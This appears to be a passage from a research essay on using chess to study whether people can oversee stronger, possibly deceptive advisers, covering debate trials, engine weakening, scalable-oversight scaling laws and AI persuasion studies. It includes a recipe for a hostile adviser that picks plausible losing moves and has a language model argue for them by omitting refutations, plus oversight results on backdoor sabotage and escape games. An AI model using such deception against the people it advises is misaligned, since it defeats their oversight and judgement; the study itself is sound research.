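Whole games are also an inefficient way to study deception, because they take hours and a hostile adviser may lie on only two or three moves. Richard Willis, a strong amateur, had suggested using single positions instead. Zane took up the idea in *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, asking for positions with one move clearly better than the rest. Advisers rated about 2000 should nearly always be able to find that move, and the advisee should not be able to find it alone. Most of the positions should depend on long-term plans, since a short forced win is often easy to check.

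On 22 November, Willis (2023) posted two such positions in *AI debate* and wrote arguments for two imaginary AIs in each, one honest and one dishonest. Willis meant the exercise for players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com and asked readers not to use an engine.

In the fixed debate, readers saw the finished arguments and could not ask questions. Black could trade queens at once or first move the queen to a better square. The honest AI recommended moving it, which was the stronger choice. Three readers preferred the trade, including the two strongest players, rated 2100 on the US scale and 1900 on Chess.com. One reader who leaned towards the honest AI distrusted the other AI because it skipped some of White's possible replies. Another guessed correctly, mainly because the trade looked natural for a human, so the surprising move had probably come from a computer.

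The 2100-rated reader called the honest AI's case against the exchange "total nonsense". Willis replied that the argument was sincere. A reader rated about 1450 agreed with the honest AI at first, then noticed that its long variation left out a strong bishop move for Black and wrongly concluded that the AI was hiding something. Stockfish later confirmed that the bishop move was best, so the reader had found a real mistake. Willis acknowledged that the position was a poor test, because Black stood better after either move and choosing the wrong one made little difference.

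The open debate had a much clearer answer. White's pawn on the square g4 needed support. The honest AI recommended h3, which moves the h-pawn one square to protect it. The hostile AI recommended h4, which moves the h-pawn two squares and prepares an attack. The engine scored h3 at about +2 for White and h4 at about −2, a difference equivalent to four pawns. Readers could question both AIs, with Willis answering for each, but the AIs did not respond to each other.

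The 1450-rated reader took up the challenge and questioned the AIs resourcefully. They asked one AI about a position without revealing why it mattered. They asked the hostile AI what would happen if Black blocked the attack with a knight, and whether Black's queen could take the pawn on h4. They also bluffed, saying that they trusted neither AI and would choose between two other moves, both of which the engine scored as level. Willis, who was playing both AIs, saw through the bluff and could not keep this from affecting both AIs' answers. The reader chose h4, with 75% confidence that the hostile AI was the honest one.

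The hostile AI misled the reader about what happens if Black takes the undefended pawn on g4 after h4. It had said at the start that the capture fails because White then gives a series of checks and wins a rook for a lesser piece, and the reader never questioned this. White does win that material, but Black is still winning at the end of the sequence. The reader could not see why, even when Stockfish carried the line six moves further.

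The honest AI had given a clue while discussing one of the moves in the bluff. It mentioned the same series of checks and said that White would gain material but stand slightly worse, because the blocked pawns left the rooks with little to do. The reader did not connect this with h4. Willis thought that a direct question to the honest AI would have revealed the disagreement, but that the reader would still have had to decide which AI to believe. The reader concluded that 75% had been far too confident, and that they would have needed at least two more questions to find the mistake.

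### Why the arguments did not settle it

Long variations failed because a variation follows only one path through the game. To show that a move wins, an adviser needs one good answer to every possible reply. Strong players dismiss nearly all replies at a glance, but weak players cannot do this reliably. In the fixed debate, the honest AI's main line was nineteen single moves long. The 1450-rated reader said that after about three moves they could no longer rule out a hidden trap, and would have to go with whichever AI was more persuasive.

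A reader who follows a variation to the end still has to judge the final position. Debate works best when an argument depends on something the judge can check, such as whether a quotation appears in a text. In the open debate, the hostile AI's argument depended on a count of the pieces, which the reader could check and which was correct. But the important question was whether the extra material was worth anything, and it takes a stronger player to judge that.

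General principles are easier to follow, but both sides can use them. In the fixed debate, one AI appealed to control of an open file, a column without pawns where rooks are strong, while the other appealed to a well-placed knight and White's weak pawns. These are all real advantages, and only concrete variations can show which matters most in a given position. Willis recognised during the discussion that arguing over tactical lines would not resolve the debate, and that two AIs could probably argue equally well from basic principles.

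Better presentation might improve some of this. The 1450-rated reader spent so much effort checking the honest AI that little was left for its rival, and would have preferred to finish with one proposed move before starting on the other. A commenter suggested a longer debate with shorter variations, but doubted even that would be enough. A stronger judge would have made more difference. Willis asked the 2100-rated reader to stay out of the open debate because that player was likely to solve the position for everyone.

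## Setting the size of the gap with adjustable engines

Deception Chess could not show whether a wider gap helps hostile advisers, because its two games had different players. With an engine, an experimenter can run the same program at ten different strengths and keep the advisee, the opponent and the rules the same. But different ways of weakening an engine produce quite different kinds of player.

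### Weakening an engine

The simplest method is to let the engine search less. An experimenter can cap the search depth, the thinking time or the number of nodes, which are the positions the engine examines. A node limit usually suits an experiment best, since under a time limit the engine plays better on a faster computer. Doubling the computing power adds something like 300 Elo points when the engine has very little of it, but only about 30 after ten doublings. Evenly spaced node limits therefore don't produce advisers of evenly spaced strength, and the experimenter has to check each setting by playing games.

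Some engines stay strong with no search at all. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for Leela that picks a move after evaluating the position once. It played at about 2370 on a scale taken from earlier engine tests. Reducing search cannot weaken a network that already plays without it, so a beginner-level adviser would need a different network.

Stockfish also has a built-in strength setting. The user enters an Elo rating, which the program converts into an internal skill level. At reduced levels it compares several candidate moves and sometimes plays an inferior one at random. The developers added the rating option in 2019. In the accompanying note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), they wrote that the ratings were mostly meant to be consistent with each other, and that the link to an outside rating list was "a bit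 weak". The setting also stops at 3190, several hundred points below full strength, so experimenters who want advisers between those two levels have to use node limits.

The number of moves an engine suggests also affects the quality of its advice. An engine that lists several candidate moves has less time to spend on the best one. According to test data in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), Stockfish 15.1 lost 97 Elo points when it had to calculate two lines instead of one, and 235 points with five. For a fair comparison between an adviser that names one move and one that offers five, an experimenter would have to give the second more time.

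### Why weak engines don't play like weak people

A person rated 1200 may have a sensible plan and then leave a queen where the opponent can take it. An engine that searches five moves deep never does that, but it can fall into a trap one move beyond its limit, even one that looks obvious to a person. An engine weakened with random errors plays even less like a person, because it may make ten excellent moves and then a blunder that few people would consider. If an honest adviser made such a blunder, the player it advises could easily mistake it for sabotage.

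In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) ask whether reducing a system's performance makes it behave more like a person, which they call the "attenuation problem". They limited Stockfish to depths from 1 to 15 and counted how often each version chose the move that a person had played in an online game. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. All of them, including the weakest, matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100. For players of almost every rating, the best predictor was one of the strongest versions, although it played far better than they did. Versions of Leela taken from partway through its training did not imitate players of a particular level either. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

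Their alternative was Maia, the human-like program that Hamade and colleagues later used as a partner for strong engines. It has the same type of neural network as Leela, but learned from games between people instead of games against itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players within a 100-point rating range. Maia chooses its move without search, because adding search made its predictions worse. The versions matched up to 53% of human moves, and each did best on players rated close to those whose games it had learned from.

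Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input, grouped into eleven bands. Maia-3, introduced by Monroe and colleagues, accepts any rating on a continuous scale. It matched 57.1% of players' moves in a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. No program could come close to 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

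Maia-3 needs supplementing for experiments with very strong players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) gave a second network both Maia-3's predictions and Stockfish's scores for the sixteen most likely moves. In blitz games by people rated above 3000 on Lichess, this raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1% to 66.1%. Below 2800 it made little difference. Presumably the best players calculate more of what an engine calculates, and a network that only recognises patterns misses this. Carlson also had to remove accounts that belonged to engines or that Lichess had flagged. These accounts had supplied at least three-quarters of the unfiltered data at that level.

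Time pressure is another weak point. A model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) that accounts for the clock beat Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points when players had almost no time left. The comparison is a little unfair to Maia-3, whose training data left out the rest of a game once a player had under 30 seconds. Still, an experimenter who wants to simulate someone like Max, who blundered because he thought his time was running out, would need a model that accounts for the clock.

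Even a good human-like model may not play at its labeled rating. If it always picks the likeliest move, it leaves out the unusual blunders that individual players make, so it tends to be stronger than the people it imitates. Sampling moves according to their predicted probabilities restores many of those blunders. With either method, the experimenter should measure the model's strength in games.

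A program can also contain chess knowledge that it doesn't use at a low setting. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy averaged about 96% and hardly varied between rating settings. When the researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns that activity into a move, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

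This could be a problem for the design by Miller and colleagues, in which a program learns to be the advisee. If Maia-2 were the advisee, training might bring out chess knowledge it already had, and its results would improve even if it got no better at judging advice. To check for this, the experimenter would have to test it again without an adviser after training.

### Handicaps and lopsided games

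Game results measure a rating gap well only when both sides score regularly. A player 800 rating points ahead scores 99%, and one 1,000 points ahead scores 99.7%. If no games are drawn, it takes about 1,100 games at each gap to separate these scores by two standard errors. About 26 games each are enough to distinguish an equal opponent from one 200 points stronger. In a very lopsided match, the weaker side's few successes may also result more from software crashes than from its play.

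Chess players have traditionally dealt with such mismatches by giving odds, meaning the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. In 2023 titotal, a blogger who estimated their own strength at about 1100 on FIDE's scale, used this method against Stockfish 14. The estimated ratings implied that titotal would win roughly one in 1.3 million games from a normal start. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about twenty in a row before titotal drew a game, and titotal first won about thirty games after that.

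The experiment responded to the argument that people could not defeat a far more intelligent AI, whatever resources they had. titotal concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can make up for a huge gap in skill, and that such an advantage might help humanity if it discovered a rogue AI early.

Stockfish was a poor opponent for measuring how large the advantage has to be. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly, and against perfect replies every move loses when it starts without a queen. It therefore does little to set problems for a fallible opponent, and titotal could win by exchanging pieces until the extra queen decided the game. LeelaQueenOdds, a bot on Lichess, uses a network trained to play without a queen. According to a post in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the training opponent was a program simulating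 a human master. The bot has performed at between roughly 2000 and 2900 on Lichess, depending on the time allowed. titotal's Lichess ratings were 1200 in blitz and 1600 in slower games, so an extra queen would not be nearly enough for titotal to beat this bot.

It is not clear how much of the improvement comes from practising with missing pieces and how much from expecting human mistakes. An earlier version of Leela, which simply allowed for weaker replies, played reasonably well when missing a rook and a knight but badly when missing just one bishop.

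Stronger players have trouble with smaller handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a bot that starts without its queen against an opponent missing a knight, a handicap of about six pawns. Kaufman, who ran the challenge, offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes each and an extra second per move, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, succeeded, by 20 to 14. Nobody else scored even half the points at that speed. The bot performed at about 2580 on FIDE's blitz scale, and more than a hundred points higher in faster games.

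Every engine can still be beaten if its handicap is large enough. One near-beginner needed only about ten games to beat a Leela odds bot that started without its bishops and knights. titotal's general conclusion therefore still holds for chess, but the estimate that a queen is more than enough of a handicap for an 1100-rated player to win does not, because it was based on how Stockfish played in a situation its developers had not prepared it for.

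Handicaps are useful for keeping a match close, but they are a poor unit for measuring the gap between players. Experimenters should be careful about converting them into rating points, because the same handicap seems to be worth more to a stronger player. Kaufman once guessed that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because a child that age will soon lose a piece anyway.

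### Strong moves in small doses

An experimenter can also vary how often the strong engine helps. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) measured how much a player gains from a few engine moves per game. Two copies of Stockfish set to 1500 Elo played each other, and a third, set to 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves. Without help, White scored 0.51, slightly more than half because White moves first.

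The helper first compared the likely result after its own choice with the likely result after the moves a 1500-rated engine would make. With one intervention available, it stepped in when the difference reached about 0.2 points. When it had several, it used a lower threshold for the first and became stricter as they ran out. Keren compared this with replacing moves at random:

| Moves replaced | White's score, random moments | White's score, chosen moments |
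|---|---|---|
| One | 0.512 | 0.656 |
| Two | 0.533 | 0.762 |
| Three | 0.553 | 0.838 |
| Four | 0.570 | 0.907 |

The figures vary a little within the paper and between its versions. The introduction to the January version gives a score of 0.67 for one intervention, and a later version reports up to 0.705 for one and 0.822 for two. One well-timed move is therefore worth roughly 100 to 150 Elo points, while five randomly timed moves, which scored 0.585, are together worth about half that.

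People would probably gain less. Keren found that human players score about 0.08 points less than engines from equally promising positions because they make more mistakes later. Keren suggested subtracting that amount, which would leave a person with about 0.58 to 0.63 points after one intervention.

In Keren's games, the weak player always accepted the help, so the scores measure the value of good advice, not how well anyone can judge it. Choosing when to help also required expertise, because the helper had to know both the strong move and what the weak player would do without it. A person who could consult an engine only twice in a game might well use both consultations in positions where any sensible move would do.

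### Oversight as a function of an Elo gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each language model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each, because a model may be better at catching deception than at deceiving. The difference between the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings gives the chance that oversight succeeds.

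The next step was to relate these ratings to the models' general ability. For this, Engels and colleagues used the ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They expected each relationship to have three parts. Below some level of general ability *g*₁, a model cannot play the game at all, and its rating *E* stays at a floor. Above a second level *g*₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, so *E* stays at a ceiling. In between, *E* rises in a straight line:

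*E* = floor + α(*g* − *g*₁)

The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

This shape was tested on a simple version of Nim. Two players count upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed the expected floor, slope and ceiling, though with some scatter among the weaker models.

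Engels and colleagues then used four games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers had to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, the Guard was the judge. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspected programs for hidden sabotage, and in Wargames it tried to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. The slopes varied considerably between games. In Debate, stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis improved faster than the Guards, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write sabotage that worked. Working sabotage from stronger models was no harder to spot than working sabotage from weaker ones.

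From the fitted lines, they estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a target 400 Arena points above it:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates are also for "nested" oversight, in which the Guard may supervise a slightly stronger model, which then supervises a stronger one, up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and two steps at 70% each give 49%. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game.

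A gap of 400 points also lies outside the data for *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. The models listed in the accompanying blog post range from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two of them was 274 points. The estimates depend on the lines staying straight beyond that, without reaching a floor or ceiling. Arena points also differ from chess points. A 400-point Arena lead means that people prefer one chatbot's answers about ten times out of eleven, which is little direct evidence of how well it hides sabotage.

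Language models played both Guard and Houdini in these experiments, so the percentages do not estimate how well people would supervise an AI system. In chess, an experimenter could test people directly, and at gaps far wider than those in the Arena data.

### An experiment with a rising adviser

Suppose a club player rated 1500 plays many games against an opponent of equal strength. Before each game, the experimenter randomly chooses whether the player's adviser is honest or hostile and how strong it is, from 1500 up to the strength of a full engine. The player knows how often advisers are honest, but not whether this one is or how strong it is.

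The player's score at each strength would be misleading by itself, since it can rise simply because the honest advice gets better. To find out what the player's judgement contributes, the experimenter can subtract the score available without any judgement:

outcome = score with advice − the higher of the scores from ignoring all advice and from always obeying

A positive value means the player did better by choosing when to listen than by following either fixed rule. The experiment needs a substantial share of hostile advisers, because otherwise the player could hardly improve on always obeying.

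An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Assume that 60% of advisers are honest, and that obeying a hostile one earns an average of 0.05 points per game. The player never rejects honest advice, and plays alone in the games where they recognise a hostile adviser. As advisers get stronger, the player recognises fewer of the hostile ones:

| Adviser's lead in Elo points | Ignoring all advice | Always obeying | Hostile advisers recognised | Player's score | Outcome |
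|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 90% | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 80% | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 50% | 0.66 | +0.09 |
| 800 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 20% | 0.65 | +0.04 |
| Full engine | 0.50 | 0.62 | None | 0.62 | 0 |

The player scores 0.62 both with advisers who are 200 points ahead and with a full-strength engine, but recognises most of the hostile advisers in the first case and none in the second. The outcome falls from 0.12 to zero, which shows the loss of judgement. In the top row, even perfect recognition would only bring the outcome to zero, because an adviser of equal strength cannot help the player.

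The scores for honest advice stop rising at a lead of about 800 points, when a player who always follows the advice already wins 99% of games. The outcome measure can still show whether the player avoids hostile advice, but testing whether honest advice keeps improving would require a stronger opponent or a handicap.

The two fixed rules also need accurate scores. Programs can play the constant-obedience games without a human, but the player has to play the unaided games. When the two scores are close, taking the higher of two noisy estimates tends to set the standard too high and make the player's judgement look worse than it is. Even if both scores are known exactly, detecting an outcome of 0.12 at two standard errors takes about 65 games, and detecting one of 0.036 (shown rounded to 0.04 in the table) takes about 700.

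No single engine works well across the whole range of adviser strengths. Human-like networks are a sensible choice near the player's own level, where Stockfish's random blunders could be mistaken for sabotage, and node-limited engines are better at higher levels. Switching between them changes the style of the advice as well as its strength. Using both kinds at one or two strengths in the middle would show whether style affects the results.

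It would also help to first run a version without hostile advisers, in which the player receives suggestions from two honest engines of different strengths and tries to work out which is stronger. People may find it easier to tell an engine rated 1800 from one rated 2100 than 2700 from 3300, or they may prefer the weaker engine because its moves look more like their own. If a player cannot tell which of two honest advisers is stronger at a given level, a failure to spot a hostile one at that level may have little to do with deception.

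Keren's results suggest that fewer games would be needed if advice were offered only when the choice of move matters a great deal. But players would then know that a position is critical whenever they were offered advice, which is valuable information in itself. The adviser would therefore have to give advice in some quiet positions too.

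## Building a misleading chess adviser from engine analysis

An experiment that varies the strength of its advisers needs hostile ones at every level, and a stronger engine is not automatically better at deceiving people. An honest adviser can recommend the engine's first choice, but a hostile adviser can't recommend its last choice, because that move usually gives away a piece in a way that anyone would notice. Engines rank moves by how well they do against the best replies, not by how plausible they look to a person. Of two moves that both score −250, one may be absurd and the other a mistake that half of all club players would make.

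### A recipe for plausible losing moves

An experimenter could fill this gap by combining an engine with a model of human play and a language model:

1. A full-strength engine scores every legal move, and the experimenter converts the scores into winning chances.
2. The experimenter keeps only the moves that lose enough to matter.
3. A human-like program such as Maia, set to the advisee's rating, estimates how likely such a player is to choose each of these moves.
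4. Among the likelier ones, the experimenter prefers moves whose refutation comes several moves later.
5. A language model writes the argument for the chosen move.

The conversion in step 1 matters because losing 150 centipawns can decide a level game but makes little difference to a player who is a queen ahead. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg rounded Stockfish's scores to the nearest tenth of a pawn and looked up how often people with that score had gone on to win. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. The same threshold would be sensible for step 2.

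For step 4, the experimenter can run the engine at depth one, then two, then three, and note the depth at which the move's score drops and stays low. This is only a rough measure, because engines look further ahead in some lines than in others.

Maia's estimates are not quite what step 3 needs, because they predict what people play without advice, while the adviser needs to know what advice they will accept. In the first game of Deception Chess, Alex often recognised that a suggested move was good even though he would not have considered it himself. If the advisee was going to play the losing move anyway, the adviser gains nothing by recommending it. The best losing move to recommend is therefore one that the advisee finds believable but would probably not have chosen alone.

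### A worked example

A well-known opening trap shows how the steps fit together. After 1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 Nf6 4.Bg5 Nbd7 5.cxd5 exd5, White can capture a pawn with the knight (6.Nxd5). The pawn looks free, because if Black's knight on f6 recaptures, White's bishop can take the black queen behind it. But Black recaptures anyway, and after White takes the queen, Black gives check with a bishop. White's only legal reply is to block with the queen, which Black then takes. When the captures are over, Black has won a knight for a pawn.

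The moves are real, but the numbers in this table are illustrative. They are for a White player who is rated about 1200 and has a 52% chance of winning before the move.

| White's move | Winning chances lost, in points | Chance that White plays it unaided | Black's replies needed to expose it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e3 | 0 | 35% | – | Best move |
| Nf3 | 1 | 30% | – | Loses too little |
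| Bxf6 | 3 | 8% | – | Loses too little |
| Nxd5 | 25 | 12% | Two | Good bait |
| Bh6 | 33 | Under 0.1% | One | Too obvious |

Bh6 is a worse move than Nxd5, but it simply lets a pawn take the bishop. For Nxd5, the language model can write that the bishop pins the knight and that White wins the queen if Black recaptures. Both statements are true, and the model only has to leave out the check to mislead.

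A deep refutation is also harder for the opponent to find. Suppose that White's winning chances fall to 27% if Black finds the right reply, but rise to 62% if Black misses it and White keeps the extra pawn. If *q* is the probability that Black finds it, White's chances after Nxd5 are

0.27*q* + 0.62(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.9 this is about 31%, well below the original 52%. At *q* = 0.5 it is 45%, and below *q* = 0.29 the bad advice helps White. The experimenter should therefore also run the human-like program from the opponent's side to estimate *q*. The best trap is one that the advisee misses when it is several moves away but the opponent sees when it is closer.

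### Can a program predict human blunders?

No published experiment seems to have combined all these parts, but researchers have tested some of them separately. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network, separate from Maia, to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder. Half the moves in their test set were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the position, and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings, their remaining time and the engine's score.

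Blunders are less common in real games than in that test. If one move in ten is a blunder and the network is equally accurate on blunders and other moves, only about 22% of its warnings will be correct. That is a poor rate for a program meant to warn players, but less of a problem for a hostile adviser, who can wait, over about forty moves, for the position with the highest predicted risk.

Predictions were better for positions that many people had faced. A larger network predicted whether more than 10% of players had blundered in such a position, and was right 76.9% of the time, again on a balanced test. Almost all of these positions came from the opening or the endgame, because middlegame positions rarely repeat. The result therefore provides little evidence about the middlegame, where a hostile adviser would have most of its opportunities.

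Maia can estimate which bad move a player will choose, but its predictions get less accurate as the moves get worse. Even so, it predicted blunders better than nearly every version of Leela. It was far worse than the specialised network at predicting whether a player would blunder at all. A hostile adviser would probably use the specialised network to decide when to mislead the player, and Maia to decide which bad move to suggest.

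### Language models as helpful and malicious advisers

Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the last step of the recipe in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. Five language models took turns as player and adviser on ten puzzles. A planning program gave the adviser the correct solution, much as an engine would in chess, so the adviser did not need to be good at the puzzle. The player could make up to twice as many moves as the shortest solution required. Players solved 87.6% of puzzles with a helpful adviser and 36.8% with a malicious one.

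Robinson and colleagues defined the persuasion rate as the share of cases in which the player produced the adviser's preferred outcome after receiving advice, counting only cases where the player would not have done so alone. They defined vigilance as the player's ability to use good advice and resist bad advice. To measure it, they scored each puzzle solved with an adviser as +1 and each failure as −1, then averaged the scores, leaving out cases where the player did what the adviser wanted both with and without advice.

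| Model | Solved alone | Persuasion rate as malicious adviser | Vigilance, no warning | Vigilance, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 0.55 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were almost equally good at the puzzles, but with malicious advisers GPT-5 still solved about 88% of them and Grok only about 24%. Skill at a task therefore does not guarantee resistance to bad advice about it. Five models are too few to show how the three abilities are related in general, but *AREG*, by Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim, also reports only a weak correlation (0.33) between persuading and resisting, in an experiment where models tried to extract money from each other in negotiations.

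The vigilance score also depends partly on skill, since a player who follows good advice but fails to solve the puzzle still gets −1. Claude Sonnet 4's low score may partly reflect this. The model also sometimes described the correct solution when told to mislead. The most effective misleading hints led the player into a position where the puzzle could no longer be solved. GPT-5 consistently used these, while Gemini and DeepSeek more often suggested detours that wasted moves. The chess recipe likewise involves finding a single move that does lasting damage.

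In a later version of the study, Robinson and colleagues gave six newer models practical tasks, such as choosing which code change to merge and avoiding scam websites. The models succeeded 71% of the time alone, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice. Warning them about possible deception raised success with malicious advisers by 18 points but lowered it with helpful ones by 16. When asked to rate the outcomes directly, the models rated the malicious adviser's preferred outcomes far lower than the good ones. This suggests that they could often judge the options but did not use that judgement when an adviser argued for the wrong one.

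### How people respond to a misleading argument

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied human advisees. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In one experiment, the last discussion covered the participant's most confident correct answer, and a language model argued for the wrong one. It persuaded 42% of participants. A bare hint that named the wrong answer persuaded 17%, so a written argument probably makes a hostile adviser considerably more persuasive.

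The adviser's record mattered only when participants learned the correct answer after each question. With this feedback, an adviser who had been right four times persuaded 67% of participants of the final false answer, and one who had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a statistically significant difference. A chess player gets some feedback when a suggested move loses a piece, but may not notice a slightly bad move for the rest of the game.

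Confidence protected participants mainly when they were right. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that models arguing for the truth had an advantage of only about 1 percentage point over models arguing for a falsehood when participants were 50% confident, but 17 points when they were 90% confident. This suggests that a hostile chess adviser should choose positions where the advisee has no strong opinion. These may not be the positions where an unaided player is most likely to blunder.

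Some falsehoods were hard to defend. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for a wrong answer about the growth of a sourdough starter, it conceded in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although these left out the sourdough question. Human advisers conceded in 6.4% of theirs. In final discussions, GPT-5 persuaded people of false answers 63% of the time, compared with 33% for human advisers. A language model with an engine might therefore be a much more dangerous adviser than the volunteers in Deception Chess, who had to invent both the bad moves and the arguments.

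### Who gains if every adviser has an engine?

Zane barred engines from Deception Chess, but volunteers disagreed about what would happen if the advisers had them. All agreed that the hostile advisers would gain a huge advantage if they alone had engines. If both sides had engines, a hostile adviser could set much deeper traps, but the honest one could look up the refutations.

One volunteer thought that the honest adviser would gain more from an engine. An ordinary engine finds good moves and shows why bad ones fail, but it has no function for finding attractive mistakes or inventing problems with good moves. Giving details also tends to favour the honest adviser, because the advisee can ask for scores and variations without revealing which ones they plan to check, so a liar has to keep them all consistent. The volunteer acknowledged that someone could modify an engine to help the hostile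 side, but thought this would be difficult.

The recipe above makes a misleading adviser easier to build, and a similar method could produce false objections to good moves. The hostile adviser would look for replies that seem strong in a shallow search but fail in a deeper one, then show the variation only up to the point where it still looks convincing. The honest adviser could expose the trick by extending the variation, provided the advisee can follow the extra moves.

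In the Nxd5 trap, the honest adviser would almost certainly win the argument, because the refutation takes four moves and ends with a simple count of the pieces. In Willis's debate over h3 and h4, the hostile side's variation did win material, and the reader could not see why the final position was still bad. A hostile adviser with an engine should therefore prefer mistakes whose refutation ends in a position that the advisee cannot judge, even if the refutation is short. Engines probably help the honest side in tactical positions and the hostile side when the advisee cannot judge the final position. If the only adviser is hostile, that adviser keeps the whole advantage because nobody else is there to point out the refutation.

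An experiment could settle much of this by giving engines to neither side, to each side alone, and to both. Another volunteer suggested allowing each adviser about three engine consultations per game. A hostile adviser could save them for the best moment to mislead the player, while the honest adviser would have to guess when that was.

### Controls

The most important control is an honest adviser who recommends odd-looking moves. If honest advice always looks natural and hostile advice always looks slightly strange, an advisee can succeed by rejecting anything strange, without detecting deception. If the bait always looks natural, an advisee with the same habit will accept it and seem gullible. The experimenter should therefore use good and bad moves to which Maia assigns equal probability, and include both natural and odd examples of each. An advisee who accepts natural moves and rejects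 odd ones at the same rates from both advisers is judging only the moves' appearance.

The test also needs honest advisers who make mistakes. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues noticed when an adviser was often wrong, but could not tell whether it was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them. Adding a weaker engine as an honest adviser would show whether chess players can tell the difference. Its errors should hurt the player's position about as much as the hostile adviser's misleading suggestions do.

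The same language model should write the arguments for both advisers, in the same style and at the same length, so that the writing does not reveal which adviser is hostile. In some games, the advisers should name moves without giving reasons, which would show how much of the harm comes from the argument. An engine can check every variation in the text to separate false claims from true ones that leave out the refutation.

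Before some of the adviser's suggestions, the experimenter should show the advisee the move without the adviser's name or argument and ask how good it looks. If the advisee rates the move as bad but then plays it on the adviser's recommendation, the problem is persuasion rather than chess skill, which is the problem if the advisee thought the move was good from the start. Famous traps like Nxd5 would be unsuitable because some players will have learned the refutation from a book.

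## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In the experiments described so far, the player's knowledge of chess is fixed. An overseer might also improve by learning chess ideas from the engine, which would narrow the capability gap without weakening the engine. People often learn from strong programs by copying their moves, as Go players did after AlphaGo, but the moves come without explanations. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere instead looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network, selected those that seemed new, and taught them to four of the world's best players.

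### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Given a position, AlphaZero's neural network estimates the result and assigns a probability to each possible move, and the program uses both to guide its search. Each layer of the network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations. AlphaZero learned without human games, so these numbers did not have to correspond to anything a chess player would recognise.

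McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero's network represents many human chess concepts. The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and computed the value of a set of known concepts in each. Some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept they trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. If the total predicts the concept in new positions, the layer contains that information in an easily readable form.

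They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved rapidly. Accuracy usually rose through the first half of the network's twenty layers and then levelled off. The network's relative values for the pieces also approached those in beginners' books after about 128,000 steps.

A probe shows that a network contains some information, but the network may not use that information to choose moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) therefore measures how much the moves favoured by each layer of another chess network would raise or lower the value of each concept.

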